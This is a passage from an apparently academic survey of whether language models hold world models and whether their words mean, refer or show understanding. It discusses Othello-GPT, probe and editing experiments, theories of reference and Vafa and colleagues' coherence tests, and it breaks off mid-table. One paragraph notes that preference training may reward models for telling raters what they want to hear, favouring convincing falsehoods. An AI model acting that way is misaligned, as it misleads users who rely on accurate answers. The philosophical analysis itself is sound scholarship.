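By construction, f(a) stands in the relation R′ to f(b) exactly when a stands in the relation R to b, so the states mirror D perfectly. If Z contains the activations for twelve colour words, D could be twelve colours, the months of the year or twelve forks. Saying that *some* relation on D mirrors R therefore implies only that D has twelve members.

*Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), which compares language models with brain scans, notes that restricting which relations count makes a correspondence non-trivial. Abdou and colleagues did this by choosing the relation among colours in advance, which was how similar the colours look. The models' activations could easily have failed to match it.

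Restricting the relations may still leave several candidates for what a state represents. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that different networks of physical properties could stand in the same relations, and structure alone wouldn't determine which of them a state is about. Patel and Pavlick's rotated colours illustrate this. GPT-3 did as well with false codes as with true ones, so its grasp of how colours relate can't have tied "orange" to a particular code. The sixty examples in the prompt did that. Those examples paired words with numerals, so they tied text only to other text.

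Causes can remove this kind of ambiguity. A photograph of one identical twin looks just like both twins, but it is a photograph only of the twin who was in front of the camera. Goldstein and Levinstein use this example to explain causal theories of representation, and they suggest that a longer chain of causes might connect a model's states to cats, since cats cause people to write about cats. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, appeal instead to a chain that runs through a linguistic community. Williams sees a significant obstacle for causal accounts of a model's internal states, because people often write about things that are absent, long gone or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is not a very reliable sign that a coconut is nearby.

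Another way to narrow the candidates is to ask which correspondences the system relies on. A rat's place cells correspond to many things, but the rat finds its way home because they correspond to places.

### A match with colours or with colour words

The match that Abdou and colleagues found could be real and still be a by-product of word statistics. People use "turquoise" and "teal" in similar sentences, partly because the colours look similar, so the statistics of colour words have a structure similar to that of the colours. Model activations that mirror those statistics will also mirror the colours to some degree, even if the colours play no further part in explaining what the model does.

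Williams therefore argues that states have content about the world only if the system *exploits* their correspondence with the world. This condition has two requirements.

The first is *causal sensitivity*, which means that the system's processing has to respond to the internal relation. Suppose neurons differ slightly in colour, and somebody pairs them with European cities so that darker neurons go with colder cities. The shades still wouldn't represent temperature, because nothing in a brain responds to the shade of a neuron.

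Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found some evidence that language models respond to relations among their states. When a model answers a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers add a particular list of numbers to its activations, which changes the output they lead to from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same numbers while the model was processing other countries, "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu", which suggests that the model treats "capital of" as a step in a constant direction. The method had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it only made the right city more probable without changing the answer. Williams suggests that the model may compute the step from France to Paris and apply it to Poland, but he admits that he is speculating.

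The second requirement is *success relevance*, which means that how well the system does its task must depend on how closely its states match what they are said to represent. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and the brain might even respond to the distances between its own patterns. But the brain doesn't represent the asteroids, because they have nothing to do with whether the frog catches prey.

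### Warsaw and Kraków

It's much less clear what counts as success for a text-bound model. "Warsaw" may be a good answer to a question about Poland because it is true, or because it is the word people usually write next.

Williams separates the two tasks by imagining that Poland moves its capital to Kraków. At first few people hear about the move and nobody retrains the model, so it keeps answering "Warsaw". The model is now failing if its task is to name the capital, but it is doing as well as ever if its task is to predict the likely next word, because most people still write "Warsaw".

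A model whose task is prediction could still exploit different correspondences. It might work out a country's true capital first and then adjust for the writer, for example by introducing a mistake if the text seems to come from someone bad at geography. It would then be using facts about countries to predict words. Or it might rely only on how words such as "Poland" and "Warsaw" occur together.

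Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model exploits the correspondence between its activations and the world. Researchers would adjust the activations in one layer to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and measure how much this helped the model. They would then do the same for the pairs of names that most often occur together. The test works only where the two sets of pairs differ, as they may for Australia, which people probably mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra. If the first adjustment helps more, the model is exploiting the correspondence with the world.

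For a model whose only task is prediction, "helps" would mean "makes the model give a higher probability to the words that people actually write". Representing the facts could still help in this sense. Even if "Sydney" appears near "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, most sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" probably end with "Canberra".

Chen and colleagues (2023) carried out roughly half of this experiment. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, then shifted the activations for a city towards or away from its true coordinates. Shifting them away made the models much worse at completing sentences about which country the city is in, while shifting them closer helped only slightly. They attributed the small improvement to the models already being close to their best.

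This is decent evidence that the models use something map-like, but Williams has two reservations. First, Chen and colleagues scored the answers by whether they were true. Neither model had been trained to do anything but predict text, so probability would have been a fairer standard. Second, they didn't compare the map with the statistics of place names. If pushing the activations out of line with those statistics would have done as much damage, the experiment doesn't show that the map itself mattered.

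### What training rewards

Williams looks at a model's training to decide what its task is. He draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour that produces them. For example, a frog snaps at any small, black, flying thing, but the habit persisted because such things were usually food, so the frog fails when it snaps at something inedible.

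Pretraining on text adjusts a model towards whatever word came next. If the text is false, training moves the model closer to the falsehood and does nothing to correct the error. Millière and Buckner attribute to the philosopher Patrick Butlin the worry, based on this, that next-token prediction seems to be the wrong kind of goal to give a model's states the function of carrying information about the world.

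Coelho Mollo and Millière think that later training on human preferences can provide such a function. People who rate a chatbot's answers look for accuracy, among other things, so this training favours internal states that help produce accurate answers. Williams reaches a similar conclusion about the model's task. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument applies to text-only models, so they conclude that a model needs neither images nor a body for its states to be about the world. Even a model also trained on images might lack such states if its training didn't favour them. They don't claim that a model with such states would understand anything.

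The weak point is that preference training rewards what raters believe. A rater who hadn't heard the news about Kraków would prefer "Warsaw", and the network trained to stand in for the raters would learn the same preference. Goldstein and Levinstein, who are otherwise sympathetic to the models, describe this stage as training them to tell people what they want to hear. A false answer that convinces the rater earns as much reward as a true one, whereas a frog gets no food from an inedible object that looks like a fly.

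Defenders can say that raters usually prefer an answer because it is true, and that occasional mistakes don't change what the training is for. That seems right to me, but a similar point applies to pretraining. Authors mostly write "Warsaw" because Warsaw is the capital of Poland. If the facts behind a rater's judgement help to determine a state's function, defenders need to explain why the facts behind an author's sentence don't. The best explanation is probably that some raters check an answer and mark it down for being false, whereas pretraining never penalizes a model for repeating an author's error. How much this matters depends on how carefully the raters check.

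Goldstein and Levinstein accept pretraining itself as the right kind of selection. It preserves parameters that reduce prediction error, much as evolution preserves traits that help animals reproduce. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training adjustments aren't, since both processes create a difference between working properly and going wrong. They also suggest that tracking the world may be a good way to predict text. For example, a model will predict a physics textbook better if it has learned some physics. They conclude that language models meet the main conditions for representation, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires.

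The comparison with evolution weakens Butlin's doubt. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet we say that a frog's brain state has the function of detecting flies, because it helped frogs leave descendants by detecting flies. By the same reasoning, a state could have the function of tracking capitals even if training rewarded only the right words. We would still need to show that some state helped the model produce those words by tracking capitals rather than by tracking the words. The physics textbook makes this plausible, but showing it requires an experiment like the one with capitals.

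Bender and Koller claim that a model can't learn meaning from form alone, but they allow that additional kinds of data could teach it. A rater's preference is data of this kind, because it is a judgement by somebody who understands the answer. If a model's states come to be about the world only through preference training, then the model is consistent with their claim. A counterexample would have to be a model that acquires such states from predicting text alone.

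### Othello-GPT under the same conditions

Othello-GPT learned only by predicting moves, so human ratings don't complicate its case. Millière and Buckner treat it as close to an ideal example of an exploited correspondence, but they call the same claim about full language models more controversial.

The probes and the disc-flipping edits show that the network meets the conditions of information and use. The edits are also evidence that it is sensitive to relations. A disc affects which moves are legal only in combination with other discs along the same line, so the network has to combine its states for several squares to predict the legal moves correctly after an edit.

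The edits produce something like misrepresentation. The transcript still implies that a disc is white, but the edited state encodes black, and the network predicts moves that are illegal in the actual game. A mistake that the network made without an edit would be more convincing. Researchers could collect the rare positions in which its top prediction is illegal, check whether the probe reads any disc wrongly there, and test whether correcting that disc in the network's state also corrects the prediction.

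The problem of Warsaw and Kraków hardly arises for this network. If the program that wrote the games chose at random among the N legal moves at each turn, then the probability that it played move m was

P(m | moves so far) = 1/N if m is legal on the current board, and 0 otherwise

A move is therefore possible exactly when it is legal, and training rewarded both at once. Millière and Buckner note that Coelho Mollo and Millière say, more tentatively, that predicting moves in a formal domain such as a board game can sometimes give states the right kind of history without human feedback.

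Predicting the next move would differ from following the rules of Othello if the program that generated the games had a bug that occasionally let it play an illegal move. A network trained on those games would learn to expect the illegal move, so it would predict the games well but get the rules wrong. Chess games between people separate likely moves from good ones, since Karvonen's network seems to predict weak moves for weak players. But they barely separate likely moves from legal ones, because even weak players nearly always move legally.

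Likely and legal moves coincide in Othello-GPT's games, which makes it a clean example but also limits what researchers can learn from it. Williams's experiment needs two structures that differ. The board differs from simple statistics, such as how often D3 follows C4, and those statistics wouldn't explain why the edits work. But the board is much harder to separate from the full set of possible continuations, because in these games it determines all of them. A sceptic could say that the network tracks which moves may follow which, and that "the board" is our name for the most convenient way of doing so.

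### Whether a board is a world

Goldstein and Levinstein themselves raise the objection that an Othello board isn't really part of a world outside the sequence. They describe the rules of Othello as "essentially a kind of language", in which some moves are grammatical and others aren't, and they doubt that learning those rules shows that a model has captured how physical things behave.

The comparison with grammar deserves serious consideration because the subject of a sentence, like the board state in a list of Othello moves, isn't marked in the text. A model has to infer the subject, which limits the verbs that can follow. People don't generally take this ability as evidence that a model represents anything beyond language. Perhaps Othello-GPT has likewise learned just the grammar of a language whose only words are the names of squares.

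By Bender and Koller's definition, though, the board probably counts as something outside the sequence. They accept purely hypothetical worlds, so it would be odd to exclude an imaginary board. Othello moves also act on the board, as when playing F4 turns over the disc on E4, whereas the subject of a sentence is part of the sentence itself.

A better reason for caution is that an Othello transcript can hardly be wrong about its board. If two people play on a real board and one of them forgets to turn over a disc, the transcript no longer matches the discs, and we can ask which of them the network's states would match. They would match the board that the rules imply, since that is all the network could work out. In the games that trained Othello-GPT, the rules and the moves alone determined the position, so there was no separate board for the transcript to get wrong.

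Most text describes things that don't depend on it in this way. Poland has the same capital whatever anybody writes, and a newspaper can get it wrong. The transcripts used to train a network on random games of Othello never misreported the board, so the network's success can't show whether a model trained on newspapers would track Poland itself or only what people write about it.

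## The view that meaning, reference and understanding need something other than a world model

On a fourth view, finding a world model inside a language model wouldn't show whether the language model's words mean anything. This would be so even if a model trained only on newspapers had internal states that tracked which city is the capital of Poland, those states could be wrong, and the model relied on them when it wrote.

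People on both sides of the debate hold versions of this view. Some sceptics think that a model with a perfect world model would still lack whatever makes words meaningful, such as an intention to tell somebody something. Some defenders of the models think that a model's words can refer to Warsaw even if it has no world model. Neither position depends on Othello-GPT having an internal representation of the board.

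Meaning, reference and understanding need to be discussed separately, because a theory of one may not cover the others. On a given theory, a good world model could be *sufficient* (a system with one needs nothing else), *necessary* (no system can do without one) or *irrelevant* (having one makes no difference).

### Meaning as what a speaker intends

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a string of words has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions. They claim that language models can't have those intentions, so what the models produce has no meaning.

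To defend the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman named Sita who sees something in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is an animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to be talking about that. They expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention fixed what she said, even though her listeners had a more natural interpretation.

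Pronouns raise the same problem. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers would take "she" to be Maya, but if Sita can't see far without her glasses, they may take it to be Sita. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if nobody intended either reading, there is no fact about what the sentence means. They extend the argument to all words because conventions are arbitrary. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean part of a car in Britain, and a speaker has to adopt one set of conventions or the other.

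Small children speak meaningfully without having thoughts about conventions, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only *implicit* beliefs and intentions. An implicit belief consists of internal units that correspond to things in some domain and have properties that vary with the properties of those things. An implicit intention is a connection between such units and behaviour. For example, Sita implicitly intends to say that an animal is stuck in the window if her thought that an animal is stuck there explains why she says it.

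By that standard, world-state experiments are evidence about the second premise, because they test whether a model has internal states that correspond to a situation and explain its output. The disc-flipping edits show almost exactly this for an Othello board.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model does not answer questions the way a person does. If you ask Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she works out which places you mean, remembers that the F train stops near the university, and tells you. A model, they argue, only computes which token is likely to come next and has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult. They add that it encodes "bat" the same way whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment. A transformer can also process proteins or brain scans, and they doubt that anything inside a language model marks its numbers as representing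 words.

The point about "bat" holds only for the first step of processing. In later layers, the activations for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Probes and edits could test whether they differ in the right way. The binding experiments also suggest how a model might settle the question of the glasses. If the model has bound the glasses to Maya, and this makes it continue with "Maya took them off", something inside the model favours one reading.

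Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that such a state concerns the token "Maya" and not a person, but that objection is about reference and has little to do with intentions. A better reply is that representing who is wearing the glasses is different from wanting to tell somebody about it. On the intent-based account, then, a world model isn't sufficient for stating facts about a situation, though it seems necessary, because a speaker has to represent the situation in order to intend to describe it.

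Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why chatbot outputs are so useful if they are meaningless. They answer that readers supply an *ersatz meaning*. If an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell out "A bat is stuck in the window", you will probably read it as English, as if a competent speaker had written it. On their account, readers do the same with chatbot outputs, and choose the interpretation most likely to teach them something. But it's no accident that a chatbot usually gives sensible directions, whereas the ant spells out a sentence by chance. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how people gain knowledge from outputs that assert nothing, and a full answer would probably have to mention what happens inside the model.

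### Meaning as a change in information

Speakers' intentions play no part in the dynamic account that Belinda Li and colleagues used for their beakers and chests. On this account, a sentence's meaning is its effect on an information state, the set of situations still possible. If I is the information state and φ merely reports a fact, the new state is

I[φ] = {s ∈ I : φ is true in s}

If the sentence describes an action a, the new state is

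I[a] = {a(s) : s ∈ I and a is possible in s}

where a(s) is the situation that results from doing a in s. Suppose the key could be either in the chest or on the table. "You take the key out of the chest" eliminates the situation in which it was on the table, and changes the remaining one so that the key is in your hand.

World-state evidence bears on this account more directly than on any other, because the account holds that knowing what a sentence means is just updating correctly. Tang and colleagues' finding that some models gather the facts only when a question arrives isn't necessarily a problem. The formulas specify which situations should remain, and a system could work that out at the end, just as you can calculate a bank balance from a list of payments without keeping a running total. The models' mistakes are a problem, because a model that drops the hat from Box 3 after reading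 that somebody removed a hat from Box 0 has made the wrong update.

A model that updated its world-state representation correctly for every sentence of English would meet all the account's requirements, but the account doesn't explain why contains(chest, key) is about chests. It assumes that the words already have an interpretation, so another theory has to explain reference.

### Meaning as a role in reasoning

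In 2022, Piantadosi and Hill answered Bender and Koller by appealing to *conceptual role semantics*, on which a word's meaning depends on the role its concept plays in reasoning. They pointed out that many meaningful words, such as "and", have no obvious referent. On this view, someone means "and" by the word if they are disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of A and B from "A and B". A language model could follow this pattern without ever having seen anything.

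Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electronic AND-gate also follows the pattern for "and". The gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the numbers could stand for high and low voltage or for bright and dim lights. In their view, the pattern amounts to the concept "and" only if A and B are propositions, and they have already argued that a model's outputs express no propositions. The objection therefore depends on their argument about intentions. Someone who rejects that argument can reply that the sentences standing in for A and B have roles of their own, which a gate's voltages lack.

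Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, suggests that a model has learned such roles if and only if it has learned a world model. To infer that somebody who bought a car bought a vehicle, for instance, you need to know that cars are vehicles. But Søgaard defines a world model differently from the Othello research, as a network of relations among concepts that is at least partly recognisable to people and covers a large share of everyday life. The lexical database WordNet could qualify, but a representation of seven beakers would cover too little, just as two pairs of words are too few to make an English–German dictionary.

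Experiments on boxes and boards therefore test only a small part of what this theory requires. Someone who can't tell that a box is empty after its only item is removed hasn't mastered the role of "empty" or "remove". Tracking states is necessary for mastering words like these, but it shows little about whether a model has mastered "vehicle" or "unless". A broader test is also hard to apply, as Søgaard admits, because a model that has only learned to distinguish nouns from verbs may look like one that distinguishes things from processes.

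### Meaning as a place in a practice

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) rejects the assumption that richer internal representations bring a system closer to meaning, and calls a world model "a representation without a practice".

The idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words have meaning through their use in shared activities. On this view, a machine may print correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice in which other people can correct you and ask you to justify yourself. Fenoglio combines this with the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion. If you tell a friend that the shop is open, you commit yourself to that claim. Your friend can challenge it, draw conclusions from it, and trust you less if the door is locked. Brandom explains what words represent in terms of these commitments and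 the reasons people give for them, instead of the other way round.

Fenoglio argues that in conversations between people and language models, only the people decide whether an answer is correct and bear the consequences of acting on it. On this view, an answer that nobody reads has no standing. Improving the model makes this easier to forget but doesn't change it.

Fenoglio considers the reply that a good world model is selective. A design by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, keeps only the details that matter for the prediction at hand, which sounds more like how people use words. Fenoglio answers that engineers choose the system's goals and so decide what counts as relevant, whereas members of a practice can argue about what counts as relevant and revise it.

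On this account, no experiment on a model's activations could show that the model means anything. Fenoglio says that his criterion concerns a system's position, and that he designed it so that no behaviour could satisfy it. This is not a fault in itself, because a fact about a system can be real without being detectable inside it. For example, no brain scan will show whether a chess player has registered for a tournament.

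But if meaning is a kind of standing, the dispute is no longer about what a model can learn from text. A robot with cameras and hands would lack that standing just as a model trained only on text does. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could grant it to an artificial system, which might then come to mean something without any change to its parameters. So even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't support Bender and Koller's claim that training only on form is the obstacle to meaning.

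### Reference through a chain of speakers

Luke reads a one-sentence article, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats the sentence to a friend. He had never heard of Peano and wouldn't recognize him. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. But Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, so he must have referred to him.

Mandelkern and Linzen use this example to introduce the *causal-historical* theory of reference, which goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke. Somebody gave Peano his name, other people picked it up, and each speaker's use is linked through earlier uses to Peano. On this theory, Luke's beliefs about Peano don't affect whom he refers to when he uses the name.

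Their other example comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Even before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Speakers on both planets have the same beliefs, so Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to the word's history, which involves a different liquid on each planet.

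They then apply the theory to language models. Bender and Koller treat a model's input as bare form, but the string "Peano" in the training text comes from people who used it to refer to Peano. If a model belongs to their linguistic community, its word "Peano" can refer to him just as Luke's does, without any experience of him or correct beliefs about him.

Structure alone doesn't tie an internal state to keys rather than ships. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the word "key" in the training text would provide that tie, because its history leads back to keys. A world model would then be neither sufficient nor necessary for reference.

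Gomes and Shyam (2024) make a similar argument about knowledge in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*. They say that people base most of what they know on other knowledge rather than on direct contact with things, and that over centuries people have written a great deal of this knowledge down. They conclude that the octopus's lack of contact with the islands doesn't by itself prevent him from knowing about them.

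### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

Kripke's own version of the theory is less favourable to language models, because it requires someone who learns a name to intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, your "Napoleon" doesn't refer to the emperor. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, infers that on Kripke's view intentions are part of what makes a name refer, and he doubts that language models have them.

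According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention would have to be very slight, such as a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen have no clear argument that a model can have such an intention, and see none that it can't. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider a general intention too weak, because it wouldn't settle which bat a speaker means.

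Cappelen and Dever hold that a name used by an AI system refers to whatever is the main causal source of the information associated with it. Søgaard counts them and Koch among those who think reference depends on a place in the right communicative chain, not on a world model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to Cappelen and Dever's account by pointing out that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the main source of what a model has learned about the name, then a model that tells a bank customer called Muhammad his credit score would be talking about Ali.

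Lederman and Mahowald, and Pepp, compare a language model to a copying device. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the photocopy is meaningful but argue that a language model doesn't preserve meaning in the same way. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would learn the same parameters and produce the same outputs, so they conclude that the model's outputs can't be sensitive to meaning.

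It's hard to see how the statistics could stay the same. If "key" meant "drawer", people would use the word differently, unless the world they described differed to match. In that case, the example becomes another Twin Earth case. The same words produced by two identical models would refer to different things because the words had different histories, which is what the causal-historical theory predicts.

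Ostertag's main objection, which doesn't mention intentions, is that the history of the word "water" can't explain why it refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was also present wherever people used the word for water. The history does explain why the word doesn't refer to XYZ, since there was no XYZ around. Deferring to chemists doesn't solve the problem either, because a chemist who wants more warm water for a bath will accept ordinary water, while one running a sensitive experiment with isotopes means something more specific.

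This is a good objection to the idea that history alone gave "water" its reference. It is weaker against the idea that a newcomer can inherit a reference that speakers have already fixed, however they fixed it. Ostertag accepts that if deference isn't essential, nothing in principle prevents a model's words from referring. Kripke's condition remains, but his aardvark example suggests that it is meant to exclude people who give an old name a new use, and a model trained to continue text as its authors would is unlikely to do that. I wouldn't call such training an intention, but it has much the same effect.

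### Reference through structure

Some philosophers and scientists still look for reference in a model's internal states. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, answer Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position, which locates meaning in the speaker's mind. Søgaard thinks that a word's place in a structure fixes its reference for some words, such as colour terms, and that a chain of speakers fixes it for others, such as proper names.

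Søgaard's evidence for structure includes translation without a dictionary, which he argues would be impossible if models had learned only how words relate to other words. But, like the matching of Othello models, such translation only pairs one set of symbols with another. Søgaard allows for this by distinguishing *weak* reference, to some other representation of the world, from *strong* reference, to the world itself, and he claims evidence only for the weak kind.

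Søgaard also criticises the view that models acquire reference only through training on human feedback. If a model were already so good that this training changed nothing, the view would imply that the model refers to things after the training while an identical copy without it does not. Søgaard finds this absurd. But those who think reference depends on causal history already accept such cases. For example, they hold that a photograph of one identical twin is not a photograph of the other, even if the twins look alike.

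### Understanding beyond tracking

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) ask whether having a world model amounts to understanding, prompted partly by Andrew Ng's remark that language models understand the world to some extent. They define a world model as internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They use three cases from philosophers and scientists to argue that human-level understanding involves more than a world model, but they don't argue that AI systems can't understand.

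The first is Douglas Hofstadter's computer made of dominoes. Each domino springs back up shortly after it falls, so chains of dominoes can carry signals round loops and test whether a number is prime. To test 641, you place 641 dominoes in a row at the start and tip over the first. The dominoes in one stretch will fall if the machine finds a divisor, but they never fall. A system that tracks every domino can explain this only by the fact that their neighbours never fell, nor did the neighbours of those, but the better explanation is that 641 is prime.

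The second case is mathematical proof. Henri Poincaré observed that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in the order they do, not just whether each one is valid. Gupta and Pruthi illustrate this with Don Zagier's proof that every prime which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. The proof can be worked through by hand for a small prime such as 13.

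1. List every set of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which x² + 4yz = 13. There are three: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1).
2. Zagier gives a complicated rule that turns each triple into a triple on the list, and that takes you back to where you started if you apply it twice. It exchanges (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1), and leaves (1, 1, 3) alone. For every such prime it leaves exactly one triple alone and pairs off the rest, so the list always has an odd number of members.
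3. Now use a simpler rule, which swaps y and z. It also pairs triples off, and since the number of triples is odd, it must leave at least one alone. Here that is (3, 1, 1).
4. In a triple that the swap leaves alone, y equals z, so x² + 4y² is the original prime. For 13, this gives 3² + 2².

Anybody can check these steps, but checking them doesn't show why Zagier chose those triples or how he came up with the complicated rule. Gupta and Pruthi borrow some tests of understanding from the philosopher Jeremy Avigad, such as picking out the key step and explaining why it was natural to try. A system that represents a proof as a series of states, each following from the last, could verify the proof and still fail these tests.

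The third case is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits and give off light when they jump to a lower one. Gupta and Pruthi, following Karl Popper, argue that you could picture all this perfectly and still not understand the theory, because you would also have to know what problem it solved. Bohr wanted to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies.

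A defender of the theory that understanding is having a world model could reply that the model might include more abstract states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if we can add any state we like, no example could count against the theory, because we would have put the understanding into the states ourselves.

That is right about the general theory, but particular claims about abstract states are still easy to test. Researchers could train a network to predict what the dominoes do, look for a state that distinguishes prime inputs from others, and edit it to see whether the network then predicts that the other stretch will fall. The test might well fail. If it succeeded, the network would have learned the property that explains the dominoes' behaviour, though it still might not be able to produce an explanation of why that property matters.

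Gupta and Pruthi also deliberately chose three cases in which there is something to explain. Understanding a simple story often requires less. A reader who knows that the key is now in the drawer and the box is empty has understood that much of the story, even without a theory about it.

### Grades of understanding

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* allows for both kinds of case because it treats understanding as grasping connections, which comes in three grades.

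*Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When they set the direction's value to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

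*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts to form particular facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and tracks changes. *Principled understanding* replaces many memorised facts with a compact procedure that connects them. The paper cites grokking, in which a network seems to only memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts getting new ones right. The network usually becomes simpler internally as this happens.

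On this account, tracking a situation is enough for the middle grade of understanding but not for the highest. Tracking Gupta and Pruthi's dominoes belongs to the middle grade, while the highest requires a principle like "641 is prime". The two papers therefore agree that tracking leaves something out, and differ mainly over whether it counts as understanding.

Bohr's model of the atom fits less well. A network might discover a compact procedure that gives the right frequency for every line in hydrogen's spectrum, and so seem to deserve the highest grade. But the procedure would contain no information about what had puzzled physicists in 1913, so by Popper's standard the network still wouldn't understand the theory.

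### The theories compared

The table shows what each theory implies about a world model that tracks situations correctly.

| Theory | Sufficient? | Necessary? | Irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning as a speaker's intention (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | No | Yes, for describing a situation | No |
| Meaning as a change in information | Yes, if the words already have an interpretation | Yes | No |
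| Meaning as a role in reasoning (Piantadosi and Hill) | No | Yes, for words such as "empty" | No |
| Meaning as a place in a practice (Fenoglio) | No | No | Yes |
| Reference through a history of use (Mandelkern and Linzen) | No | No | Yes |
| Reference through history and intention (Kripke) | No | Perhaps, if intentions depend on one | Perhaps |
| Weak reference through structure (Søgaard) | Only if it covers enough of everyday life | Yes | No |
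| Understanding as explanation (Gupta and Pruthi) | No | Left open | No |
| Understanding in grades (*Mechanistic Indicators*) | Yes, for the middle grade | Yes, for the middle grade | No |

The row for a history of use is the most surprising, and a crude program can test it. The program counts which word most often follows each word in an encyclopedia, then strings together likely words until it prints "Peano was an Italian mathematician". It has no internal state that tracks anything about Peano. But it got the name from people who used it to refer to him, and if that is enough, the program's "Peano" refers as well as a large language model's does. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept this, but then reference would require very little. Or they could deny that the program belongs to a linguistic community, but then they would have to say what a language model has that the program lacks, and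 the answer might well involve the model's internal states.

The name "Muhammad" is a harder case because its history leads back to millions of people. History alone can't determine which of them a chatbot is talking about when it reports a credit score. When a human speaker uses the name, the reference depends on whom she has in mind. The obvious counterpart in a model is a state that binds the name to the customer in this conversation, and tracking experiments test for this kind of state. World-state evidence may therefore be irrelevant to whether a name can refer at all, but it is relevant to which person a name refers to when several people share it, as with most names.

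## Whether the models hold one coherent state or many local rules

A model might have no single account of how objects move, even if a probe correctly reads every object's location from its activations across thousands of stories. It could use one shortcut for stories about boxes and another for stories about drawers, and the two might give conflicting predictions about what can happen next. A world model is supposed to preserve the structure of its domain, including how one situation leads to another.

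*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests for this kind of coherence that need only a model's predictions, not a probe. Several networks that almost never predict an illegal move failed these tests badly.

### States as sets of possible futures

The tests apply to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In Othello, for example, each legal move leads from one position to the next. A network has recovered such a world if, after any sequence of moves, it accepts every legal continuation and no illegal one.

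Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the whole world if it always gets the set of legal next moves exactly right. But a network that rarely errs may still be far from recovering it. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal choice in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

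They based a better test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages. Two sequences s₁ and s₂ are equivalent if, for every continuation x,

s₁x is legal ⇔ s₂x is legal

The theorem implies that the simplest description of the world needs exactly one state for each group of equivalent sequences. Two histories therefore lead to the same state when they leave the same futures open, which gives two requirements:

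- *Compression*: after two sequences that lead to the same state, the network should accept the same continuations.
- *Distinction*: after two sequences that lead to different states, the network should accept some continuations in one case and not the other, and they should be the right ones.

A single move is often not enough to distinguish two board positions. Vafa and colleagues show two Connect Four boards that allow the same next moves and share about 8.8 × 10²⁷ legal continuations of 29 moves.

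To test compression, they sampled 30 continuations that the network accepted after one sequence in a pair and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. The network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. A single disagreement fails the pair. To test distinction, they compared the shortest continuations that actually separate two states with the shortest ones that separate them under the network's predictions. Recall is the share of the actual separating continuations that the predictions also give, and precision is the share of the predicted ones that are correct.

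### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues turned New York taxi rides into sequences that give a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes between points, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic delays, and a third on random walks through the streets.

All three did very well by the usual standards. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal, and a linear probe found the taxi's current intersection in at least 91% of cases. The first network found a shortest route for 97% of new journeys. The table gives their scores on the new tests and those of two Othello networks from Kenneth Li's team. A perfect score is 1.

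| Training data | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
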